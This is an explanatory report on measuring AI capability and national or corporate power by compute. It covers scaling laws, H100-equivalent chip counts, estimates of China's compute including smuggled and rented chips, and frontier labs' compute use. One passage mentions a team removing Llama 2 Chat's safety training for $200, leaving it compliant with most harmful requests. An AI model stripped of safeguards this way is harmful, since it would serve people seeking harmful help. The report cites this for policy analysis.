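# Measuring AI capability and power by compute as frontier development concentrates

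## What analysts count, and what they infer from it

Compute is the computing power used for artificial intelligence (AI). An AI model consists largely of numbers, called parameters, which a computer adjusts step by step as it processes data. This takes an enormous amount of arithmetic on specialised chips. Outsiders can rarely inspect a model while a company is building it, but they can often find out roughly how many chips the company has and estimate how much arithmetic those chips could have done. Researchers, regulators and governments use such estimates as a stand-in for how capable a model is and how powerful its holder is, both of which are harder to observe.

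Measuring AI capability and power by compute became common when many groups were training models of widely different sizes. There are now few frontier developers, the firms that train models at or near the highest capability known at the time. A method that distinguishes large projects from small ones may not distinguish one large firm from another.

### Operations, speeds and chips

A FLOP is a floating-point operation, meaning one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. FLOP measures an amount of work, while FLOP/s measures how many of these operations a chip can do each second. Older texts write "FLOPS" for either, so the reader has to check which one the author meant.

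The usual reference chip is Nvidia's H100. Its peak speed is about 989 trillion FLOP/s with 16-bit numbers and about 1,979 trillion with less precise 8-bit numbers. The University of Tübingen's *H100* page lists figures twice as high, marked with a star because they assume "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. Using the starred figures for ordinary ("dense") work overstates the chip's peak speed by a factor of two.

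Chips differ so much that simply counting them is misleading. Epoch AI's public database, *AI Chip Sales*, converts each type into H100-equivalents (H100e) by dividing the chip's peak rate of dense 8-bit operations by the H100's and multiplying the result by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 does about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them make about 2.3 million H100e. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI estimates that the compute doubled because the newer chips were faster. Epoch AI calls the unit an imperfect proxy because it relies on the chips' specifications on paper.

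An H100e figure describes a compute stock: the capacity that a firm or country owns, hosts or can use on a given date. Training compute is a different quantity, the total operations spent on producing one model. Time and utilisation connect the two:

training compute = chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of their peak speed that chips reach in real work, where they spend part of the time waiting for data and for one another. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) assume 30% for the H100 and mention an Amazon cluster of 20,000 of these chips. At a peak of 990 trillion FLOP/s per chip and 30% utilisation, such a cluster delivers about 5.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, or 4.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days. The paper uses an estimate of 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for training GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which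 this cluster could match in 39 days.

The owner could also spend the 90 days on ten short runs of 4.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each, or train nothing and rent the chips out. A stock therefore limits what its holder can train in a given time but does not show what the holder did train. Converting a stock into operations also requires the right number format. H100e is based on 8-bit speeds, so an analyst who uses 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for a run that used 16-bit numbers gets twice the correct figure.

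### Training, inference and scaling laws

Anyone with a copy of a trained model can run it, which is called inference. Inference compute is the total number of operations used to do this. Sastry and colleagues estimate that running one copy takes perhaps a few dozen chips, while training a leading model takes thousands. But when a model has millions of users, inference can outweigh training. Industry estimates they collected from around 2021 put inference at 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use and 90% of Amazon's workload.

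The case for reading capability from training compute rests on scaling laws, which relate a model's error to the resources that went into it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained many language models of different sizes and measured their loss, the error a model makes in predicting the next token (a word or part of a word). Where neither data nor model size held the model back, loss L fell as a power of compute C:

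L = (C₀ / C)^0.050

Here C₀ is a constant that depends on the data and on how the researchers split text into tokens. Because the exponent is small, ten times the compute lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million times the compute. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude, which made it useful for planning, but it remains a fit to particular experiments. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep-learning theory, adds a floor below which loss does not fall and warns that slopes can differ between experimental regimes.

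Two years later, a second experiment changed the advice on how to divide a given compute budget between model size and data. Kaplan and colleagues had recommended that a developer with ten times the compute make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and concluded that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each. They traced part of the disagreement to the earlier team's use of one fixed training schedule for all models, which made short runs look worse than necessary. To test their conclusion, they used the compute budget of an existing model, Gopher, to train Chinchilla, which was a quarter of the size, on more than four times the data. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tasks and scored 67.5% on MMLU, a broad exam-style test, more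 than seven points above Gopher.

The table applies Kaplan and colleagues' rule of thumb, six operations per parameter per token, to both models and to a later one from Meta. The model sizes and token counts come from *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026).

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | about 1 | 5.0 × 10²³ |
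| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 20 | 5.9 × 10²³ |
| Llama 3 8B | 8 billion | 15 trillion | about 1,875 | 7.2 × 10²³ |

Gopher, Chinchilla and the Meta model used similar amounts of training compute, but Chinchilla was clearly better than Gopher, and the Meta model is small enough to run at a fraction of the cost of either. Training on twenty tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget, but a developer who expects heavy use has reason to train a smaller model on far more tokens per parameter to save on inference.

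Chinchilla is also an example of algorithmic progress, the improvement in methods and data that lets developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. Analysts account for this progress by calculating effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained since some reference date. If methods have become four times as efficient since then, a run of 10²⁵ FLOP counts as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The multiplier is an estimate, and often a much less reliable one than the operation count.

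Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of a stronger one, also makes training compute a less reliable guide to capability. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) describes an early case, Orca, a 13-billion-parameter model that learned to imitate the reasoning of far larger ones. Counting only the operations that trained the student model leaves out the compute used for its teacher, so the student can look more capable than its compute would suggest.

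### How compute became a policy measure

Much of the current practice goes back to an analysis OpenAI published in May 2018, titled *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* but cited by later writers as "AI and Compute". OpenAI named algorithms, data and compute as the three drivers of AI, and tracked compute because the other two were hard to measure. It counted the operations used to train each model rather than measuring the size of the biggest data centre, because it considered compute per model the number most likely to track how powerful the best models were.

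AlexNet, an image-recognition model from 2012, is a simple example of the method. Its makers trained it on two gaming chips for five to six days. At 1.58 trillion FLOP/s per chip, 5.5 days of training and an assumed utilisation of 33% give about 5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. A direct count of the operations in the design gave 4.7 × 10¹⁷. (The 20,000-chip cluster above would do the same work in less than a tenth of a second.) OpenAI aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough to show that compute had grown 300,000-fold between AlexNet and the game-playing system AlphaGo Zero, doubling every 3.4 months.

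Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, answered within two months that growth at that pace would soon become unaffordable. In a longer series in Sastry and colleagues' paper, training compute doubled about every six months from 2010 to 2023. Over the same period, the number of operations a dollar could buy took two years or more to double, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips, and fewer developers could afford the largest runs.

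OpenAI's post also contained evidence against reading too much into the measure. An appendix listed important results that had needed little compute, including "Attention is all you need", the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind modern language models. Training the paper's model took about one nine-hundredth as many operations as training a translation system on OpenAI's main list.

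Sastry and colleagues turned the measure into a programme for policymakers in 2024. They recommended compute as a point of intervention because of four properties:

- It is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and it sits in a large building.
- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, which nobody can do with a published algorithm.
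- It is quantifiable. Chips have serial production and known specifications, whereas talent has neither.
- Its supply chain is concentrated. One company, TSMC, made most of the advanced AI chips, on machines that only ASML builds, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-centre graphics chips.

A trained model, by contrast, rates low on the paper's scale for both detectability and quantifiability, which is a good reason to monitor compute instead. But all four properties concern how easily a government can find, count or withhold compute, not how well the amount of compute indicates what a model can do. The paper calls training compute only a "high-level proxy" for capability. Detection also has limits, because a data centre may be underground, and finding one does not show what its chips are doing.

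### Three inferences in one sentence

Commentators on AI often infer the power of a country or firm directly from a number of chips. This involves three separate inferences, and the evidence for each is different.

Scaling laws and a long record of larger runs producing better models support inferring a model's capability from compute. But scaling laws predict loss rather than the task performance people care about, and performance on a particular task can jump suddenly as models grow. Some researchers attribute the jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which gives no credit for a nearly correct answer in mathematics. Others reply that all-or-nothing success is what matters in use. On either view, analysts can't tell in advance from a forecast of loss which tasks a model will manage.

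General test scores are weak evidence of weapon-relevant capability, meaning a model's measured ability to help with cyber attacks or with biological or chemical weapons. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, reached superhuman performance with less than 10²³ FLOP, about a two-hundredth of the GPT-4 estimate. This shows how little compute a specialised biological model may need, though AlphaFold 2 is not a weapon. The US executive order of October 2023 set its reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences a thousand times lower than for others. Safeguards can also be cheap to remove. Sastry and colleagues cite a team that spent $200 and used one chip to remove the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, after which the model complied with the vast majority of harmful requests.

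Inferring an actor's power from its compute or AI capability requires the most additional evidence. Coercive capability is an actor's ability to force others to act against their will, through arms, sabotage or denial of something they need. A good model adds to it only if the actor also has skilled people, some means of acting on the world, and opponents who cannot easily defend themselves. Estimates of this kind have been wrong before. Sastry and colleagues cite the "missile gap" of the Cold War, when mistaken figures for Soviet missiles created political pressure in the United States to build more.

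### What can concentrate

"AI is concentrated" can mean that a few actors own the chips, that a few use them, that a few have the best models, or that a few people inside a firm decide what happens to the chips and models. Data on one of these do not show whether the others are true. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) placed about 75% of the performance of the world's AI supercomputers in the United States and 15% in China, but cautioned that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, because many are available through the cloud. For a similar reason, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) separates the compute developers use from the compute they own.

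Suppose a cloud company owns a million H100e and rents 700,000 to one developer, which uses most of them to serve customers. A rival owns 300,000 H100e, uses nearly all of them for research and trains a better model than the developer does. The cloud company owns the most compute, its tenant uses the most, and the rival leads in frontier models. The cloud company also has some power over its tenant because it can cut off access. We can't tell from these figures who within the rival can order a training run, copy the model or direct its use. It could be a board, a chief executive or a few engineers.

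### When the comparison covers only a few actors

Rough estimates were good enough when the models being compared differed greatly in training compute. If one model used a thousand times as much as another, Kaplan and colleagues' exponent implies a loss 29% lower, and an error of a factor of three in the ratio changes that only to 25% or 33%. Two frontier developers may differ by only a factor of two. The implied difference in loss is then about 3%, and the same error could mean that the developer with the smaller estimate used more compute.

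Differences in method also matter more when only a few developers are being compared. Gopher and Chinchilla had the same compute budget, but Chinchilla performed better, and the reason is public only because DeepMind published it. Frontier developers now disclose less about both compute and methods. Across hundreds of models such differences may roughly average out, but among four or five firms one unpublished improvement could reverse the ranking. Compute is probably more reliable for ruling out actors that have far less of it. An actor with a hundredth of the leaders' compute is unlikely to have trained a comparable model from scratch, although it may have rented chips, distilled someone else's model or stolen a copy. Each inference on the way from chips to power therefore needs to be checked for whether it still holds among a few actors that all have a great deal of compute.

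## Counting a country's AI chips

No public register records how many AI chips each country holds, so analysts estimate how many chips each of the few companies that design them has sold, then work out where those chips went. The sales estimates are fairly good, but dividing them among countries is much harder, especially for China, because some chips enter the country illegally and Chinese firms rent others in data centres abroad.

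### From company accounts to a world total

Chip designers rarely publish unit sales, so Epoch AI's researchers mostly estimate them by dividing revenue by price. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) takes the revenue Nvidia reports each quarter from data-centre computing hardware, splits it among chip types using the company's remarks to investors, and divides each part by an estimated average price. For the A100, the H100's predecessor, sales of about $1.77 billion in February and March 2022, divided by $12,000 per chip, give 147,645 chips. An A100 does about 0.315 times as many 8-bit operations per second as an H100, so these chips count as 46,554 H100 equivalents (H100e). The 90% interval runs from 35,763 to 60,376, or from about a quarter below the estimate to 30% above it.

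The researchers use different methods for other companies. Google has mostly kept its TPU chips for its own data centres, so they estimate what it paid Broadcom, which oversees production, and divide by a price per chip calculated from the manufacturing cost and Broadcom's profit margin. At a margin of 60%, a chip that costs $1,000 to make sells for $2,500. For Amazon, they assume that two large campuses with about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips hold roughly half of all those in use. For Huawei, they rely on outside analysts, whose estimates differ widely. The US Commerce Department put Huawei's 2025 production at 200,000 Ascend AI chips, while the research firm SemiAnalysis put it at about 800,000, close to the number the database uses.

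A disclosure by Nvidia's chief executive allows a rare check of the method. He said the company had shipped four million chips of the Hopper generation (the H100 and its close relatives) and three million of the newer Blackwell generation by October 2025, excluding China. The model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million, about 8% too high and 15% too low. For Google's TPUs, the compute estimate has been less stable than the chip count. A January 2026 revision changed the assumptions about how quickly Google had moved to newer TPUs, among other things. It raised the estimated number of chips by only 5% but their estimated compute by 36%.

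Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* gave a world total of more than 15 million H100-equivalents (H100e). A later figure, which covers chips sold by the end of 2025, is about 20 million. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the compute sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling about every nine months.

### From sale to installation

A chip that appears in the sales figures may not be in use yet. Suppliers record revenue when they deliver to their immediate customer, which can be a firm that assembles servers. The servers then have to reach their final owner, and Epoch AI notes that installing them can take weeks or months more.

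When sales grow this fast, even a short delay between sale and installation makes the number of chips sold noticeably larger than the number installed. If the total stock grows 2.5-fold a year, 20 million H100e sold would mean about 16 million installed with a three-month delay, or 18.5 million with a one-month delay. A delay that is the same everywhere doesn't change each country's share, but some countries may take longer than others to build data centres for their chips. The sales total also includes chips that have since failed or gone out of use, although the oldest chips are a small part of a stock that has grown so quickly.

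### Assigning chips to countries

Analysts can assign AI chips to countries by the nationality of their owners, by the location of known data centres or by customs records. Chips in an American company's data centre in Malaysia count as American by ownership and Malaysian by location. In Epoch AI's ownership data, "China" covers chips that companies based there bought through official channels. The category excludes smuggled chips by default and always excludes capacity rented from foreign companies.

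Lists of known data centres are reliable about the sites they include but leave out other sites. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026) treat such data for China as a lower bound, because coverage is limited and the country discloses little about its computing infrastructure.

Customs records cover far more hardware but describe it poorly. Their product codes cannot separate AI chips from ordinary processors and PCs, according to World Trade Atlas' *AI compute supply chain*. Some imported hardware is also shipped on to other countries. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* lists Hong Kong as the largest importer of processors in 2023 and describes it as a re-export hub. About a quarter of American imports of AI-related goods come from Mexico, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*, although Taiwan makes most of the advanced chips. An analyst has to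 trace such flows to their final destination and add chips that never cross a border, such as those Huawei makes for Chinese customers.

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, published in October 2026, reports that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. An investment newsletter, Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, reports the figures by year, with the American share of new compute at 60% to 63% in each year from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. The cumulative share therefore understates how much of the newest hardware goes to the United States.

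Banyan Hill also reports that China received 18% of the chips by number but less than 10% of the compute. This implies that the average chip that went to China had about half the capacity of the average chip that went elsewhere.

### Why a sample of supercomputers gives a different split

The 75% and 15% in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, mentioned in the previous section, measure something different from the customs count, so the large difference for China does not necessarily mean that the two conflict. The paper describes machines operating in March 2025, whereas the customs count covers hardware supplied from 2022 to mid-2026. The paper also includes only systems with at least 1% of the leading machine's performance, and the researchers estimate that they found 10–20% of the world's capacity.

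That sample is uneven. It includes between 20% and 37% of all H100s, but less than 4% of Google's TPUs and only about 2% of the chips Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. Its coverage is 43% for Meta and zero for Apple. The sample is so small that a single machine, Colossus, built by Elon Musk's company xAI, accounts for almost a quarter of the American total.

The choice of unit explains part of the gap. The 75% and 15% are shares of 16-bit operations, in which the American systems have 4.8 times the capacity of the Chinese ones. Converted to H100e, the same machines come to 850,000 in the United States and 110,000 in China, a ratio of 7.7, which puts China's share nearer 10%. The conversion divides each system's speed at the lowest precision its chips support by the H100's 8-bit speed. Dividing China's entire 16-bit total by that speed gives 96,000 H100e, close to the published figure,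 so most Chinese systems seem to have been converted without an 8-bit speed. Some chips do not have one, but Chinese announcements also often leave out the chip type and the precision. The conversion counts a chip with an unreported 8-bit mode at about half its capacity. In both sources, the United States has several times China's compute, but their agreement on 10% may be partly luck.

### Smuggled chips

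The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates how many reached China despite the restrictions, using evidence from both the selling and buying sides of the trade.

Epoch AI's estimate at the export end starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that smugglers diverted almost 300,000 H100e by the end of 2025. Half of this comes from one case, in which US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting hardware worth $2.5 billion. Epoch AI then guesses what share of smuggling is discovered, using a median of about 25%, informed by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, and a range from 10% to 80%. Dividing the alleged total by 25% would give more than 1.1 million H100e, but the model's median is only 530,000 because it also discounts the allegations,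 many of which are unproven in court.

On the Chinese side, the estimate multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, the model assumes 38 to 150 sellers, each selling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. Values near the middle of both ranges on a logarithmic scale would be 75 sellers with 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips in total. The model then adds an allowance for buyers who bypass this market. Over 2024 and 2025, the method gives a median of 700,000 H100e.

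Combining the two gives a median of 660,000 H100e, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000, well within that interval. However, ChinaTalk built on a 2024 estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and Epoch AI used parts of the same estimate, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent estimates would be.

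The interval's effect on China's share depends on how much compute China obtained in other ways. Epoch AI says that 300,000 H100e is about a quarter of what China imported legally or made at home, which implies about 1.2 million H100e from those sources. The 20 million sold worldwide already includes the smuggled chips, because Nvidia sold them, so smuggling moves compute from one country's count to another's without changing the total.

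| Smuggled (H100e) | China's total (H100e) | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 290,000 | 1.5 million | 7.5% |
| 660,000 | 1.9 million | 9% |
| 1.6 million | 2.8 million | 14% |

Epoch AI also describes its median as roughly a third of China's total. If the share is exactly a third, the other sources come to 1.3 million and the range is about 8% to 15%.

Whether the 10% in the customs count already includes smuggled chips is less clear. In its summary of that result, Epoch AI mentions chips made in China but not smuggled ones. A chip carried in a suitcase leaves no customs record, but a smuggled server may well leave one. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with smuggling. A customs count would include those servers if it used China's import records, but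 would miss most of them if it used Malaysia's export records.

Legal and domestic chips alone make up 6% of the 20 million, and adding the median estimate for smuggling gives 9%, which is closer to the 10% from customs data. This suggests that the customs figure includes at least some smuggled chips, though the periods differ and the 1.2 million may leave out some smaller Chinese chipmakers. An analyst should check how Epoch AI compiled the customs figure before adding another 660,000 smuggled chips to it.

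### Rented chips

Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, in most cases legally. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated in April 2026 that China had access to 2.8 million H100e, with a 90% interval from 1.8 to 4.8 million. About 460,000 came from legal imports, 452,000 from smuggling and 904,000 from Chinese chipmakers. The remaining million or so were in foreign data centres. Out of 20 million H100e, China therefore has about 9% counting only chips inside the country, or 14% including rented ones. This difference is almost as large as the uncertainty about smuggling.

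A second analysis by ChinaTalk started from demand and also reached 2.8 million. It estimated that China's AI services and training runs need at least 558,000 H100e, then divided this by 20%, the share of the fleet it assumed was in operation at any moment. But its range for that share runs from 10% to 30%, which would put the total between 1.9 and 5.6 million, so the match with the supply-side figure is weak confirmation.

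More recent estimates are higher. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian trade-press report from October 2026, cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that China has access to 4.6 million H100e, including about one million rented abroad. In November, ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* also put the rented share at about a fifth, down from more than a third in its April estimate. That month the US Commerce Department issued a rule requiring a licence to supply chips to foreign data centres that give Chinese companies access to more than about 760 H100e. If officials enforce the rule, its customer checks may also produce better data.

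### China's official totals

Chinese officials publish national computing totals in exaflops, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. Dividing a total by the speed of an H100 converts it to H100 equivalents, but the result depends on the number format and on which machines the officials counted.

*More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) gives the Chinese government's target for 2025 as 300 exaflops in 32-bit numbers, a more precise and slower format than those usually used in AI. The target covers all national computing capacity. In 2023 China had 14 national supercomputing centres and 633 large data centres, many of which presumably do little AI work, as well as 60 "intelligent computing" centres. *China's 1,243-Mile AI Supercomputer*, an article by the data-centre contractor Introl, reports that capacity had reached 246 exaflops by June 2024. The market-research firm IDC, which *Trends in AI Supercomputers*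 uses as a check, put China at 725 exaflops in 16-bit numbers for the same year. The difference in format alone could explain the gap.

A ChinaTalk reader pointed to a government speech that put China's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. The quoted figure has no number format, so it could equal about 1.6 million H100s if it refers to 16-bit operations, or about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations. The 16-bit reading is close to the 1.8 million H100 equivalents that ChinaTalk counted inside China, but choosing that reading because it fits would not confirm either number.

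### Estimating one site from satellite images

Satellite images provide evidence that does not depend on company or official statements. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* uses them to study a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia. AI chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so the cooling equipment on and around a building indicates how much power its computers can draw. The analysts combine this power estimate with company disclosures and the likely chip types to estimate compute. They leave out the northern part of the campus because it has too little cooling for AI work.

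The analysts also look for signs that a building is running. In June 2025 the first building was structurally complete, and some of its cooling fans left coloured streaks in the image, which happens when fans are turning. In March 2026 water vapour hung over that building. A second building had new cooling towers, but there was no vapour and a crane still stood above it, so the analysts did not count it. By May they had counted it, because its fans were turning and cars were parked in front.

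| Date | Power for computing equipment | Estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 42 MW | 19,000 H100e |
| May 2026 | 87 MW | 41,000 H100e |
| August 2026 | 170 MW | 81,000 H100e |

The power estimate is useful only if the analyst knows which chips the site uses. Huawei's Horinger site needs about 2.1 kilowatts per H100e, while the 20,000-chip H100 cluster in the previous section needs about 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At that rate, Horinger's 170 megawatts would run some 136,000 H100s, so an analyst who assumed the site used Nvidia chips would overstate its computing power by about two-thirds.

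Satellite images also don't show how full the racks are, so Epoch AI assumes 76%, the rate reported for the surrounding district. If the racks were full, the August figure would be about 107,000 H100e. The forecast for another building, which is due in early 2028 and can reportedly hold 100,000 chips, uses the same assumption. At 76% occupancy and about half an H100e per chip, that building would add roughly 38,000 H100e.

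Horinger has an estimated 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, and only a few per cent of China's total. Analysts would therefore need to find many such sites to count the country's chips this way.

### Chip quality and memory

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about a quarter of Nvidia's 5.9 million. Measured by compute, Huawei's total would be 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

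Memory largely determines which chips Huawei can make. Most advanced AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory beside the processor that supply it with data quickly. Chinese factories make little HBM, so Huawei has used foreign stockpiles and smuggled parts, and designed one chip around a slower type of memory. The table combines Epoch AI's estimate of the chip mix with each chip's rated 8-bit speed.

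| Chip | Memory | Units in 2026 | H100e per chip | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | slower, non-HBM | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | stockpiled and smuggled HBM | 430,000 | 0.78 | 335,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | smuggled HBM | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

The newer 950 does fewer operations per second than the older 910C, probably because Huawei chose smaller pieces of silicon that its Chinese manufacturer can produce with fewer defects. More than 40% of the year's compute depends on stockpiled or smuggled memory. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out during 2026, so it would be a mistake to extrapolate the growth in Huawei's chip numbers to later years. With Chinese HBM alone, Epoch AI thinks Huawei's output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

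H100e also leaves out some differences between chips. The 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of the 910C, which matters for some uses, especially running models. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, and Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* found that Huawei had overtaken Nvidia as China's main source of compute, but it compared only the chips' rated speeds.

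A change in export policy could matter more than any of these corrections. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, considers a scenario in which the United States allows three million Nvidia H200 chips into China in 2026. An H200 has about the same rated speed as an H100, so these chips would equal about three million H100s, more than three times Huawei's output for the year and more than all the compute in China at the end of 2025.

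### Signs of a bad count

A reader who has only the finished number can still look for several common faults:

- The source does not say what it counts as a chip. Nvidia's chief executive has spoken of six million Blackwell chips when he meant three million, each with two pieces of silicon inside. Taking the larger number at face value doubles the compute.
- The two halves of a share have different dates. If the world's stock grows 2.5-fold a year, dividing China's 1.9 million H100e at the end of 2025 by the world total for mid-2026 turns 9% into 6%.
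- The same chips appear twice. A server smuggled through Malaysia can be in both a customs total and a smuggling estimate, and a rented one can count for both the host country and the tenant's.
- The chips would need more parts than were available. Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* tracks how much memory, packaging and advanced silicon each designer uses. If Chinese HBM is enough for only 240,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in 2026, a claim that Huawei will make a million of them from domestic parts needs an explanation.
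- The range is too narrow. ChinaTalk's median for smuggling in 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after news of the Supermicro case alone. A total for China that includes smuggled chips and claims to be accurate within 10% is not credible.

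## Finding which firms own and use the chips

A few American technology companies own most of the world's AI chips, but two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, rent nearly all of the chips they use. Compute therefore looks more concentrated when counted by owner than by user.

### Who owns the chips

According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Analysts call these companies hyperscalers because of the size of their data centres. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts Google's share at about a quarter of the world total and Meta's at about a tenth. Epoch AI counts rented chips under the cloud company that provides them, so developers that rent, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, hardly appear in the ownership data.

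Epoch AI bases its estimates of who owns Nvidia's chips on Nvidia's remarks to investors. Nvidia has said several times that its four or five largest customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but not how much each one buys. Epoch AI divides the total using financial analysts' estimates, which for 2024 came to about 21% for Microsoft, 11% for Meta and 8% each for Amazon and Google. It then checks these shares against each company's capital expenditure (capex), the money spent on buildings and equipment. If Meta's share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia chips would have made up a shrinking part of Meta's capex while Meta was expanding in AI. Epoch AI thought this unlikely and raised the share to about 13%.

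The five companies' combined share is more reliable than the share of any one company. Nvidia's remarks limit how wrong the combined figure can be, but a mistake in dividing it among the companies credits one with chips that belong to another.

### From electricity to chips

Estimating use takes different evidence. OpenAI is the only frontier developer that has published its capacity over several years, and it did so in units of electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure into H100e roughly as follows:

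1. It adjusts 1,900 megawatts to a median of 1,950, mainly because it suspects that the published figure is slightly low.
2. It works out how much compute a megawatt supports. An H100 and its share of the server and other equipment draw about 1,450 watts, so a megawatt runs about 690 of them. A GB200, one of the Blackwell chips, draws about 2,090 watts but counts as 2.53 H100e, so a megawatt of GB200s provides about 1,210 H100e.
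3. It assumes that OpenAI's chips match the mix Nvidia was selling as OpenAI expanded. With about three Hopper chips for every two Blackwells, the average is 945 H100e per megawatt.

Multiplying 1,950 by 945 gives 1.84 million H100e. The full model's median is lower, at 1.74 million, partly because it includes some older and much less efficient A100s.

The main risk is that OpenAI's figure covers whole buildings, including cooling, instead of only the computing equipment. Epoch AI gives this a 10% chance. If so, the total would fall to just over a million. As a check, Epoch AI divided OpenAI's reported cloud spending by typical rental prices. This gives 1.64 million for the end of 2025, close to the power-based figure, and 506,000 for the end of 2024, about a third more than the 384,000 from the power data.

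Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives these estimates for December 2025:

| Developer | Median (H100e) | 90% interval (H100e) | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | OpenAI's estimate of Anthropic's power capacity |
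| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta's chips, and a guess at the lab's share |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | Company statements and satellite images |

SpaceXAI is the former xAI, now part of Elon Musk's SpaceX. Its interval is the narrowest because nearly all its chips were at two sites, Colossus 1 and 2, whose size SpaceX has disclosed. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher median of 635,000, with an interval up to 787,000, because it takes into account that part of an extension to Colossus 2 may already have been running.

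The DeepMind estimate depends much more on judgement. Google owned about 5 million H100e, of which Epoch AI assumes 69% were installed and running. Google says about half of its AI compute serves its cloud business. Epoch AI guesses that DeepMind's models and research used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, or 46% overall, though it considers any overall share from a third to two-thirds plausible. The 46% share gives DeepMind 1.58 million H100e.

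The figure for Anthropic comes from an OpenAI memo to investors, which said Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. OpenAI had an interest in making Anthropic look small, so Epoch AI allows for a larger error. The memo implies that Anthropic had about 74% of OpenAI's power capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on cloud computing in 2025. Anthropic may have added most of its capacity late in the year, and it uses many Amazon and Google chips, which cost less than Nvidia's. Epoch AI also estimates that an Amazon campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e. Anthropic rents many other chips from Amazon and Google, so a total of over a million H100e is plausible.

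### The five developers' share of the world

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100e. About 16 million were running worldwide at that time if chips take three months to install, or about 12 million if they take six. The five developers' share is therefore 38% or 51%.

The 51% is probably a little too high. The estimates for DeepMind and Meta already assume a delay of about three months, and a six-month delay would reduce them too. Based on Epoch AI's figures for a six-month delay, the five had about 5.6 million H100e, or 47% of 12 million. This fits Epoch AI's conclusion that the five probably used less than half of the world's AI compute.

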